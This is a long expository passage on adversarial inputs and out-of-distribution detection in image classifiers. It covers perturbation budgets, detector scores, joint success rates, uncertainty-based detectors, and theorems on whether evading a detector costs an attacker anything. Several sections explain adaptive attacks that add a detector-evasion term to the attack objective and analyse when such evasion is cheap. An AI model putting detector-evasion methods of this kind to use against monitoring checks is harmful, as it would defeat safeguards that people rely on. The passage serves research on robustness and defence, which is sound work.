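# Attack success and out-of-distribution detection: how far adversarial inputs depart from the data, and whether evading a detector costs the attacker anything

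## Adversarial inputs, unusual inputs and how each is measured

Adversarial inputs are inputs that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-known ones are photographs with faint noise added, which an image classifier mislabels although people still recognise the object. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls the use of such inputs an evasion attack and traces early instances to theoretical work in 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently showed how to find the alterations by gradient optimisation, which means computing the small change to each pixel that raises the model's error fastest.

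Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different source than the training data and can occur without an attacker, as when a model trained on chest X-rays is given an X-ray of a foot. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) surveys the overlap between adversarial and OOD inputs, and treats them as two kinds of distribution shift, a difference between incoming inputs and the training data. New kinds of object produce a "semantic" shift, while adversarial noise produces a "covariate" shift, which changes an input's appearance but not its content. The survey places adversarial noise nearer to ordinary data than changes of style or domain.

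Adversarial and unusual inputs are both distribution shifts, so researchers have hoped that a detector of unusual inputs would also catch adversarial ones. An attacker could then evade the detector only by staying so close to real data that the attack became ineffective.

### Budgets and attack success

Suppose a small classifier f receives a 28 × 28 greyscale image of a handwritten digit and outputs either "1" or "7". The image consists of 784 numbers between 0 (black background) and 1 (white ink). Let x be an ordinary picture of a seven, with true label y = 7. The attacker submits an altered picture x′ and wants the output "1".

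If there were no limit on changes to the input, an attacker could submit a picture of the digit 1, and the classifier would be right to call it a 1. So Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, count x′ as adversarial only if the classifier gets it wrong and D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is a stated distance and ε is the perturbation budget. This assumes that changes this small never alter the true class.

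The choice of D affects which of two changes counts as larger. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel, and the L2 distance is the straight-line distance. Changing every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.1 gives an L∞ distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Turning one black pixel fully white gives a distance of 1 under both measures. The change to every pixel is therefore smaller under L∞ but larger under L2.

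A typical attack searches inside the budget step by step. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, start from a random point within ε of x, compute the gradient of the classifier's loss, step in the direction that raises the loss, and pull the image back whenever it leaves the budget. They repeat this up to 40 times, stop as soon as the predicted label changes, and try five random starts. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the classifier mislabels, whether or not a detector flags them. Stutz and colleagues count only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. Some papers also count images it already mislabelled, so if the classifier misreads 3% of clean sevens, their success rate on sevens would be 3% even without an attack.

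### Scores, thresholds and joint success

A detector gives each input x a score s(x), where a higher score is more suspicious, and rejects the input if the score exceeds a threshold τ. One can choose τ by running the detector on 1,000 ordinary digits and setting the threshold so that 50 of them score above it. This gives a false-positive rate, the share of ordinary inputs wrongly rejected, of 5%. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more ordinary inputs.

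AUROC summarises a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial (or OOD) input scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Suppose three ordinary digits score 1, 2 and 3, and two attacked digits score 2.5 and 4. Pairing each attacked digit with each ordinary one gives six pairs. The attacked digit scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Random scoring gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100% (*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, 2016).

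Attack success covers only the classifier and AUROC only the detector, so neither measures how often an attack gets past both. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, argued that an attack on a deployed system succeeds only if it changes the prediction and escapes detection. They called the share of attacks that do both the "joint success rate". Suppose the attacker alters 1,000 sevens, the classifier labels 800 of them "1", and the detector, at a 5% false-positive rate, rejects 600 of those 800. Attack success is then 80% and joint success is 20%.

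*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) reports this quantity as JOINT@5, where 5 is the false-positive rate in per cent. Malinin and Gales mostly report it at the threshold where joint success equals the share of ordinary inputs rejected, so the two papers' figures are not directly comparable.

(A warning for anyone who opens the original papers: they disagree about which class is "positive". *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) counts ordinary inputs as positive, so its "FPR at 95% TPR" is the share of OOD inputs that get through when the detector accepts 95% of ordinary ones. In *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021), where OOD inputs are positive, the same phrase means the share of ordinary inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD ones.)

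### Four meanings of "close to the data"

The statement that adversarial inputs lie away from the data can refer to at least four different distances.

The simplest is distance from the original image, D(x, x′), which the budget caps.

Distance from the data manifold is a separate measure. Almost no array of 784 numbers looks like handwriting. Those that do fill a thin region of the input space, the data manifold, and a few quantities such as slant, size and stroke thickness describe most of the variation within it. The distance from x′ to the manifold is the distance to its nearest point. Stutz and colleagues give an example from a standard dataset of handwritten characters, in which certain background pixels never vary. An attacker who changes one of those pixels even slightly produces an image with zero probability under the data distribution.

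If x lies on the manifold, x′ is at least as close to the manifold as it is to x, so an attack with budget ε ends at most ε from the manifold in the same distance measure. For such attacks, "off-manifold" means a short step in a direction in which natural data do not vary, and a detector that looks for large departures will miss it.

Probability density measures how concentrated the data are around a point, but a point with high density need not resemble typical data. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, yet typical sequences contain about 60 heads and the all-heads sequence almost never occurs. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar effect in image models. A density model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned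 higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to unseen CIFAR-10 images. The house numbers needed 2.389 bits per dimension and the CIFAR-10 images 3.464, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood. Over the 3,072 dimensions of each image, the difference is about 3,300 bits. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

Whether two images are close in internal features depends on the network as well as the images. Each layer turns an image into a new list of numbers, and two images are close when their lists are close. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes an attack by Sabour and colleagues that keeps an image looking like the original but makes its internal features resemble those of a chosen image from another class. When the researchers converted these features back into a picture, it resembled the chosen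 image. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) extends the idea to any target features at any layer.

A small change to our seven can take it off the manifold of handwritten digits, where the density is zero, while leaving it close to the original in pixels. Making the seven bigger and giving it a heavy slant moves it far from the original in pixels but keeps it on the manifold, because it is still good handwriting. If few people write sevens that way, the density there is low. Distance in the network's features can differ from distance in pixels too. Two images that are far apart in pixels can have the same features, and a neural network can also give very different features to two images that are nearly identical in pixels, which is what Sabour's attack exploits.

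An input can be out-of-distribution (OOD) without being off-manifold. Malinin and Gales picture one manifold for all natural images, with each dataset covering part of it. For a classifier trained on ones and sevens, a neatly written 4 is out-of-distribution but still on the manifold of handwriting.

Papers differ in where they locate the manifold. *GeoDetect* (2026) measures departures from it among the embeddings (internal features) of models that process images and text together. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) works with images and treats the perturbation budget and closeness to the manifold as separate requirements. To approximate moving an image back towards the manifold with little computation, it uses resizing and a reduction in the number of grey or colour levels. An input could therefore count as off-manifold under one paper's measure and near the manifold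 under the other's.

### What detectors measure

Many detectors are post-hoc, meaning that someone adds them to a finished classifier without retraining it. They differ mainly in the number they compute.

Confidence detectors use the classifier's own output. Our classifier produces two raw scores, or logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. The simplest detector rejects inputs whose top probability is low. Energy detectors use the logits z directly, through E(x) = −T log Σ exp(z/T), where the sum runs over the classes, T is a constant, and higher energy is more suspicious. Logits of 8 and 2 give a top probability of 99.75%, and so do logits of 3 and −3, because softmax depends only on the difference. With T = 1 the energies are about −8 and −3, so an energy detector may reject only the second input, while a detector based on top probability treats both the same.

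Neither score measures distance. Smith and Gal (2018) point out in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that networks give confident labels to meaningless images that lie far from all training data. In *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the usual attack algorithms in reverse to look for inputs that differ greatly from the original but keep its label. They found such inputs spread widely through the input space.

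Density detectors train a separate generative model on ordinary inputs and reject any input to which that model assigns a low probability. This method can fail, as it does with the house numbers.

Feature-distance detectors record the internal features of ordinary images and reject inputs whose features lie far from them. The Mahalanobis version measures distance from a class's average features, scaled by how much that class normally varies in each direction. Others measure distance to the nearest stored examples or estimate local intrinsic dimensionality, the number of directions in which the data spread locally. The Mahalanobis and local-dimensionality detectors date from the 2010s and still serve as baselines in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026).

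Plausible models that all fit the training data should agree near that data and diverge elsewhere, so uncertainty detectors use disagreement between models as a proxy for distance from the manifold. One can train several models (an ensemble) or run one model repeatedly with random units switched off (dropout). "Uncertainty" can refer to two different quantities. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction, and it is high whenever that prediction is unclear, for any reason. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty from lack of data, and the usual measure of it is predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the separate models' predictions. This difference is the mutual information between prediction and model, also called disagreement.

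| Chance of "7": model A, model B | Predictive entropy | Average separate entropy | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50%, 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 100%, 0% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| 60%, 40% | 1 bit | 0.97 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 0%, 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top row is a sloppily written digit that could be a one or a seven. More training data would not settle which it is, and a detector that used predictive entropy would reject it although nobody had tampered with it. In the next row, each model makes a confident prediction but the predictions differ, which suggests an unfamiliar input. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) recounts an objection by Wimmer and colleagues, illustrated by the 60/40 row, that the formula gives a disagreement near zero when models make different predictions with low confidence. The paper also stresses that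 the split between the two kinds of uncertainty is a modelling convention, and that the same variation can count as either kind depending on the models chosen.

If the picture shows a seven, the bottom row is what an attacker wants: both models are certain that it is a one, and both measures are zero. Smith and Gal note that disagreement can never exceed predictive entropy, so an attack that pushes the averaged prediction towards certainty also reduces disagreement, even if the attacker never considered a detector.

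Uncertainty scores catch some real attacks. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing web pages that passes uncertain cases to human analysts. Researchers identified 100 adversarial inputs among 4,600 such cases, mostly made with simple techniques like cropping, masking and blurring. The sample contains only inputs the detector had marked as uncertain, so it doesn't show how many others evaded detection.

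### The attacker's problem with a detector in place

Put together, the attacker has to find an x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ y, D(x, x′) ≤ ε and s(x′) ≤ τ.

An adaptive attack tries to meet all three conditions, while a non-adaptive attack tries to meet only the first two and evades the detector only by chance. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attacker as one who builds the attack after the defence is completely specified and uses knowledge of it, limited only by the stated threat model (the assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do). Some authors drop the fixed budget and look for the smallest change that fools the classifier, as *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes. Evading the detector can be added as a condition in that version too.

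Carlini and colleagues consider tests against non-adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility" because a defender cannot count on keeping the design secret, which is a standard assumption in security. Attackers can still differ in how much else they know. NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, from black-box attackers, who can do little more than submit inputs and read the outputs, with a range of grey-box attackers in between.

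In practice an adaptive attacker usually folds the conditions into one objective and climbs the gradient of

L(f(x′), y) − λ · s(x′),

staying inside the budget throughout. L is the classifier's loss on the true label, and λ sets how much effort goes into evasion. Gursoy and Mansard attacked their own detector this way. On an image classifier called Swin-T, with no pixel value allowed to move by more than 4/255, joint success was 16% with λ = 0, the non-adaptive case, and 99% with λ = 0.5. The classifier, the detector and the budget were the same in both runs. The 16% had measured mainly that nobody was trying to get past the detector.

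Requiring an input to evade the detector as well can only reduce the attacker's options. For an attacker who searches perfectly, joint success is therefore never higher than attack success without a detector, and the gap between the two measures how much success the attacker loses by having to evade it. Real attackers search imperfectly, so when an adaptive attack fails, either no suitable x′ exists or the search missed it. Carlini and colleagues warn that some defences make the gradients less useful to the attacker without removing the adversarial inputs.

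(Karunanayake and colleagues also cover attacks on the detector alone, in which someone disguises an OOD input as ordinary or makes an ordinary input look OOD. There the classifier's answer is beside the point.)

### Three claims that need separate evidence

The hope of catching attacks through their strangeness bundles together three claims.

The shift claim is that successful attacks change the distribution of inputs across a whole population. One way to measure the change is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose every attacked image of a seven has a faintly grey corner pixel and no natural one does. The total variation distance between attacked and natural sevens is then 1, the maximum. A detector that uses only the classifier's logits may still miss every attacked image, because a large shift can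 occur in a quantity the detector does not measure.

The manifold claim is that inputs that pass a detector must lie near the data manifold. "Near" has to mean nearer than the perturbation budget already guarantees, or the claim is trivial. The claim is also specific to a particular detector, and testing it requires knowing where the manifold is, or modeling it well.

The cost claim is that having to pass the detector lowers the attacker's success. It can hold when the manifold claim fails. If the detector rejects every answer given with less than 99% confidence, some attacks can no longer succeed within the budget, but the inputs that do succeed are still covered in unnatural noise. The manifold claim can also hold when the cost claim fails. A flawless detector would admit only genuine handwriting, but if almost every seven has a genuine variant within the budget that the classifier misreads,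 staying on the manifold barely lowers the attacker's success. Whether this can happen with a good classifier is partly a mathematical question, and theorems bear on it.

Arguments in the literature sometimes confuse how far adversarial inputs lie from the data with how hard it is to evade a detector. Malinin and Gales tested Prior Networks, classifiers trained to give uncertain answers on out-of-distribution data. Attacks designed to evade detection reached their target class in nearly 100% of cases against a standard network, but in only 45% and 40% of cases against two Prior Networks, after far more steps. Malinin and Gales took this as a sign that adversarial inputs lie off the data manifold. But the result is evidence of how hard it is to evade detection, and only for one family of attacks run for at most 100 steps. Prior Networks could be hard to attack because gradient search works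 badly on them, wherever the successful inputs lie, and Malinin and Gales themselves call for tests against stronger evasion attacks.

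## What theory says about attack success and distance from the data

The shift claim is easier to prove than the manifold and cost claims. If a classifier errs much more often on attacked inputs than on ordinary ones, the two groups must follow different distributions.

### How far a successful attack must shift the distribution

Let P be the distribution of ordinary inputs and Q the distribution of attacked ones. Assume that the true label depends only on the input, and let A be the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. If it errs on a share e of ordinary inputs and a share s of attacked ones, then P(A) = e and Q(A) = s. The total variation distance is at least as large as the difference for any single event, including A, so

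TV(P, Q) ≥ Q(A) − P(A) = s − e.

With e = 0.05 and s = 0.95, the distance is at least 0.90 out of a possible 1. (Here s includes inputs that the classifier misread even before the attack.)

The bound can fail if labels are ambiguous. Suppose only two handwritten pictures occur, a and b, equally often, and each is as likely to be a one as a seven. The classifier answers "1" to a and "7" to b, so it is wrong half the time. An attacker who replaces every seven with a and every one with b makes it wrong every time. Both pictures still occur equally often, so s − e is 0.5 even though the distribution of pictures has not changed.

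A total variation distance of 0.90 means that some rejection rule catches a share of attacks at least 90 percentage points above its false-positive rate. The derivation supplies one: reject x whenever the classifier is wrong about x. That rule would catch 95% of the attacked inputs at a 5% false-positive rate, but applying it requires the true label, and a defender who knew the true label would not need the classifier. The bound does not show that any usable detector, working from pixels, logits or features, comes close to this rule. (Building one may be about as hard as building a robust classifier, which is the subject of separate theorems.)

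The bound also doesn't imply that attacked inputs lie off the data manifold. An attacker not limited by a budget could collect the 5% of genuine digits that the classifier misclassifies and submit only those. The total variation distance from the data distribution would be 0.95, yet every submitted image would be ordinary handwriting. Malinin and Gales use the term "natural adversarial attacks" for misclassified natural images that lie close to the original. They consider such attacks impossible to avoid, because no model can do better than its own error rate, and ambiguity in the data limits how low that rate can go.

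An attacker with a limited budget needs a misclassified image near each original, and in high dimensions most originals can have one even if the classifier rarely errs. Suppose the data fill the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, and every point on it has the same true label. The classifier errs only on a cap around one pole that covers 5% of the surface. A random point's height above the equator is roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√500 ≈ 0.045. The cap therefore starts at a height of about 1.645 × 0.045 ≈ 0.074, and 95% of the surface lies above a height of −0.074. With an L2 budget of 0.15, an attacker can move any point in that 95% into the cap while staying on the sphere. This is a small step compared with the typical distance between two random points on the sphere, which is about 1.41.

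In the example, the ordinary error rate e is 0.05, the attack success rate s is 0.95, and no attacked input leaves the manifold. A cap is the best case for the defender because, by the isoperimetric inequality, a classical result in geometry, any other error region of the same size is within reach of at least as many points. Reducing the error rate to 1% raises the budget needed for 95% success only from about 0.15 to 0.18. Handwriting does not fill a sphere, so these figures don't apply to real digits. But the example shows that high attack success and low ordinary error do not, in general, imply that attacked inputs are off the manifold.

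### Gal and Smith's theorem

*Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018) describes a model for which an attacker would need inputs close to the data to evade an uncertainty detector. The main case is a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over all the weight settings that plausibly fit the training data, rather than a single setting. It averages the predictions of these settings, much like an ensemble with infinitely many members.

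The theorem covers two classes and a finite training set with no ambiguous images. Let p(x) be the averaged probability that x is a seven, and assume that p varies continuously with x. A prediction is confident if p is above 1 − c or below c, with c = 0.1 as a typical choice. (Gal and Smith write ε for c, but it has nothing to do with the perturbation budget.)

An input is adversarial under the theorem's definition if it lies far from the training data and still gets a confident prediction, or if a small change has turned one confident prediction into a confident prediction of the other class. A wrong answer given with 60% confidence does not count. The theorem therefore concerns joint success against a detector that rejects unconfident answers, and attack success without a detector could still be high.

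The model has to meet two conditions.

**Invariance** requires the model to give probability 1 to the correct label of every image in an extended training set. This set, which may be infinite, contains every version of the training images produced by transformations that leave the true label unchanged, such as shifting a seven two pixels to the left. The model does not train on the extended set, so its architecture has to treat the transformed versions of an image alike.

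**Uncertainty.** Because p is continuous and equals 0 or 1 at each image in the extended set, every such image has a ball around it in which p stays within c of that value. This is the continuity lemma. It guarantees that each ball has some positive radius but gives no minimum size. Outside all the balls, epistemic uncertainty, measured as the disagreement between weight settings, must exceed the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability c. For c = 0.1 that is

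H(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits.

The maximum for two classes is 1 bit. Ten fully certain models, nine answering "7" and one answering "1", disagree by exactly 0.469 bits.

The proof then splits the inputs into those outside the balls and those inside.

Outside the balls, disagreement exceeds 0.469 bits. The entropy of the averaged prediction is at least as large as the disagreement, so it exceeds 0.469 bits too. This means p is between 0.1 and 0.9, so the prediction is not confident.

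Every input inside a ball gets the same label as the image at the ball's centre, with over 90% confidence. Balls from opposite classes cannot overlap, since p cannot be above 0.9 and below 0.1 at the same point. If a perturbation moves an input from a ball around an image of a seven to a ball around an image of a one, the new input is close to a real image of a one, and in the proof its correct label is "1".

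If a detector then rejects any input with disagreement above 0.469 bits, every input that passes lies in a ball around a training image or a permitted transformation of one, and the classifier gives the input that training image's label. The manifold claim and the cost claim would both hold, and joint success would be zero.

However, the conditions as stated conflict at the edge of the balls. A point on the edge counts as outside, so disagreement there must exceed 0.469 bits. But p is above 0.9 (or below 0.1) inside the balls, so by continuity the entropy at the edge is at most 0.469 bits, and disagreement cannot exceed entropy. Using two thresholds fixes the proof. The balls stay the same, disagreement outside them must exceed H(0.05) ≈ 0.286 bits, and a prediction counts as confident only above 95%. The argument then works as before, with a detector that rejects at 0.286 bits.

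The repaired version is still very demanding. At the edge of a ball, the averaged prediction is still at least 90% confident, yet more than 60% of its entropy has to come from disagreement among the models rather than from uncertainty within individual models.

Gal and Smith illustrate why both conditions are needed with data on two concentric spheres, one for each class. A model whose output does not change under rotation needs only one training point per sphere, because rotations carry that point to every other point on its sphere. An ordinary network with this invariance makes no mistakes on the spheres but may be confident anywhere else. A Bayesian neural network without the invariance is never confidently wrong, but it rejects almost every unseen point on the spheres.

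Gal and Smith ran experiments on images of known density, but they stress that they have not proved that such a model exists. Its uncertainty has to rise "fast enough" around the training data, and they expect some architectures to fail this condition. The invariance condition is also hard to check, because nobody can list every transformation that preserves the label of a real photograph. Gal and Smith cite low test error as evidence that networks learn most of these transformations, including over 99% accuracy on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. But test error is an average over ordinary inputs, and in the sphere example an error rate of 1% still left 95% of points within a short distance of a misclassified point.

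### Confidence far from the data

The uncertainty condition applies everywhere outside the balls, however far from the data. ReLU networks, a very common kind whose units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, do the opposite of what the condition requires when inputs are very far away. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such a network's confidence approaches 100% as an input moves away from the data in almost every direction.

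Such a network divides input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Take any input x and scale it up to αx. The regions are convex, so the path cannot leave one and later return to it. Since there are finitely many, the path eventually enters a region and stays there. From then on, the logit for class k is

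α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k,

where v_k and a_k are fixed. The class with the largest slope ⟨v_k, x⟩ pulls ahead of the others without limit, and its softmax probability tends to 1. The proof requires only that no two classes have the same v_k in the region, which is almost always true of a trained network.

If the slope for "7" exceeds the slope for "1" by 0.3 and we ignore the constants, the logits differ by 3 at α = 10 and by 6 at α = 20. The network's confidence in "7" is then 95.3% and 99.75%, respectively. This holds even if the starting input x is pure noise. Dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only means that reaching the same confidence takes a larger α.

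The theorem does not strictly apply to images, because pixel values have limits and an image cannot be scaled up forever. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, then forced the pixel values back into the valid range. On four image datasets, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting noise images still received over 95% confidence.

Training can reduce this overconfidence. Hein and colleagues trained networks to have low confidence on noise images, which are far from the data, and on the most confidently classified images near each of them. On CIFAR-10, the share of noise images on which the network was overconfident fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. The training lowered confidence less reliably on adversarial images, which are small perturbations of ordinary ones. The standard CIFAR-10 network was almost always more confident on attacked images than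 on ordinary ones, with an AUROC of 3.4% for a confidence detector. The new training raised that to 51.2%, about what random scoring would achieve. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the AUROC reached 77.8% with the new training.

Averaging over weight settings also helps at long range. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, studied two-class networks with a Gaussian distribution over the weights. They approximate the averaged prediction by replacing the logit f with

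z = f / √(1 + (π/8)·v),

where v is the variance of the logit across weight settings. Far from the data, f grows in proportion to α and v in proportion to α², so z levels off and confidence approaches a limit below 100%.

That limit can still be too high for Gal and Smith's theorem. If f is 0.3α and its standard deviation is 0.2α, confidence approaches 92%, above their 90% threshold. A wider prior distribution over the weights lowers the limit, but it also lowers confidence on ordinary inputs. A follow-up paper by Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, adds components that make the variance grow faster, so that the network becomes maximally uncertain far from the data without changing its performance near the data. An attacker limited to small perturbations cannot move an input that far from the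 data.

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, show that even an exact Bayesian calculation, with no approximation, does not guarantee uncertainty away from the data. Suppose only two functions, g and h, are possible, and they differ everywhere. Once the data show that g is correct, no uncertainty remains anywhere, even where nobody has collected data. How much the remaining functions disagree away from the data depends on how many different functions were plausible under the prior.

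Some models behave as the theorem requires. In a Gaussian process (a Bayesian model that works with functions directly) with a kernel that depends only on the distance between inputs, uncertainty is roughly a constant minus the density of the data. Infinitely wide ReLU networks do not have this property. When D'Angelo and Henning ran exact inference for one on pairs of digits, its highest uncertainty on a digit image was well above its lowest uncertainty on a clothing image.

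They also found that prior knowledge can make a model less uncertain in places where it needs to be uncertain. For data with a repeating pattern, a model restricted to periodic functions had about half the test error of a general one (0.014 against 0.029), but it was also confident far outside the range of its data. This poses a problem for Gal and Smith's theorem, because building in invariances improves generalisation by ruling out functions, while the uncertainty condition needs many functions that fit the data and disagree elsewhere. The two are compatible only if the built-in knowledge applies to valid inputs and nowhere else.

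### Uncertainty within the attacker's reach

A budget keeps the attacker close to the data, so a model's uncertainty just outside the balls matters most. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Bayesian networks, including some built with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that converges on the exact Bayesian answer but is practical only for small networks.

On MNIST, an attack with an L∞ budget of 0.3 reduced the accuracy of both the HMC network and an ordinary network of the same design from 99.3%, to 0.6% and 1.1% respectively. To test detection, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones first, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates from 0% to 99%. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, a random one 50%, and one that rejected all the clean images first 12.5%.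 Their adaptive attack used 40 steps to change the predicted label and another 40 to lower the uncertainty.

| Dataset | HMC, attack on label only | HMC, adaptive attack | Cheaper Bayesian methods, adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 63.2% | 60.2% | 17.5–27.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 47.7% | 41.3% | 24.2–28.9% |

The HMC network's uncertainty was somewhat useful for detecting attacks on digits but worse than random for attacks on clothing. With the methods that need less computation, the networks were mostly *more* certain about attacked images than clean ones. Feng and colleagues used predictive entropy as the detection score, and an attack that lowers it also limits disagreement. These results don't contradict Gal and Smith's theorem, because a network that gives confident wrong answers to perturbed images must violate at least one of the theorem's conditions.

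Feng and colleagues also re-examined the experiment on photographs of cats and dogs in which Smith and Gal had reported that epistemic uncertainty helped detect attacks. They found several coding errors, including a softmax function applied twice. With the errors corrected, detection was no better than random.

Other results are more favourable, though they come from easier settings. A later theoretical paper, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), cites experiments on synthetic spheres in which adversarial inputs to HMC networks tended to have high uncertainty. Penrod, Termotto and colleagues (2022), in *Success of Uncertainty-Aware Deep Models Depends on Data Manifold Geometry*, suggest why the shape of the data might matter. They placed clusters of points along a line in a two-dimensional plane. The training data did not constrain the models away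 from the line, so members of an ensemble learned different decision boundaries there and disagreed. For perturbations along the line, all the models they tested were about equally vulnerable. Their attacks on MNIST were a mild test, because they used a substitute network and were not designed to lower the target's uncertainty.

Uncertainty scores are more useful when nobody is trying to manipulate them. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) found that Bayesian scores detected ordinary OOD inputs better than their non-Bayesian counterparts when the training set had at most 5,000 images. Uncertainty scores can also remain somewhat useful under attack if the network was trained on attacked images. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) measured how well one such network's scores separated its correct answers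 from its wrong ones on CIFAR-10, and the AUROC fell from 86.8% on clean images to 77.7% under a 100-step attack.

### A real barrier or a harder search

Malinin and Gales argue, without proving a theorem, that an uncertainty detector should constrain an attacker, who has to change the predicted class while leaving every measure of uncertainty unchanged. If training has made the model certain on familiar data and uncertain everywhere else, they reason, the attacker has to find "holes" where the training failed.

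Their own attack shows that a single output can always meet all these demands. A Prior Network outputs one positive number per class, and together these numbers describe a distribution over possible class probabilities. Suppose a picture of a seven gives 99 for "7" and 1 for "1". The attacker then aims for 1 for "7" and 99 for "1". This swap changes the answer but leaves entropy, disagreement and the other measures the same, because they do not depend on which class has which number. It remains open whether any input within the budget produces the swapped output.

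Adding more uncertainty measures does not necessarily make a detector harder to evade. On CIFAR-10, a Prior Network computes all of them from the same ten numbers, while the attacker controls 3,072 pixel values. An adversarial input that produces the same ten numbers as an in-distribution image gets the same value on every measure.

A detector prevents an attack if no input within the perturbation budget meets all the attacker's requirements. Suppose the logit for "7" is 6 above the logit for "1", and each unit of perturbation in the best direction reduces this difference by 1. The attacker needs 6 units to change the answer. If a detector rejects answers with less than 99% confidence, the logit for "1" has to end up 4.6 above the logit for "7", which takes 10.6 units. The detector therefore stops an otherwise successful attack if the budget is 8, but not if it is 11.

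When the detector's score depends on something other than confidence, the cost depends on direction. Treat the classifier and the detector as linear near the image, and let a be the smallest L2 change that flips the label. Let θ be the angle between the direction that flips the label fastest and the direction that raises the detector's score fastest. The smallest change that flips the label and leaves the score alone is then

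a / sin θ.

If the direction that changes the label and the direction that raises the detector's score are 80° apart, the attacker needs only 1.5% more perturbation than without the detector. At 30° the attacker needs twice as much as without it, and at 0° no perturbation works. Two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so evading a detector takes much more perturbation only if its score rises in nearly the same direction that changes the label. These results assume a linear model, and real networks are not linear. Training a detector on attacked images may bring the two directions closer together.

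Malinin and Gales's results fit that possibility. They trained their standard Prior Network to be uncertain on images from CIFAR-100, a dataset of other natural objects, but non-adaptive attacks still reached a peak joint success rate of 80%. When they also trained a second version on simple one-step attacks, the peak fell to 15%. They attribute the standard version's weakness to its training, which used only natural images as examples of unfamiliar data. However, a stronger attacker can search for inputs unlike any used in training. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) reports attacks aimed directly at the uncertainty estimates of Prior Networks and similar models, whose detection of OOD inputs got worse as the permitted perturbation grew. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) develops attacks that push a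 Bayesian model's whole predictive distribution towards one the attacker has chosen, so that the answer and its uncertainty both change.

Feng and colleagues recommend increasing the budget to tell whether an attack failed because no solution exists or because the search missed one. Once the budget is large enough to include a real image of a 1 that the model classifies correctly, that image is itself a solution, since the model labels it "1" with low uncertainty. If the attack still fails, the search has missed a solution that exists.

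Feng and colleagues found an example of this failure in earlier work on HMC networks, which had reported 97% accuracy on MNIST under a 40-step attack. Numerical problems had reduced many of the gradients to zero, so the attack often had no direction to follow. With the gradients fixed, accuracy under the same kind of attack was 2.2%. The success rates of Malinin and Gales's adaptive attacks are likewise only a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve against their Prior Networks.

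## Why robust detection is about as hard as robust classification

The total variation bound guarantees that a rule separating successful attacks from ordinary inputs exists, but not that anyone can build it. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that robust detection and robust classification are equivalent, ignoring computing time and a factor of two in the perturbation budget. Anyone who has a detector that withstands every attack within ε can construct a classifier that withstands every attack within ε/2, and vice versa.

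### Robust risk with and without rejection

For a classifier f that must always answer, the robust risk at budget ε is the chance that a random ordinary input x, with true label y, has a misclassified point within reach:

R_ε(f) = P(f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε).

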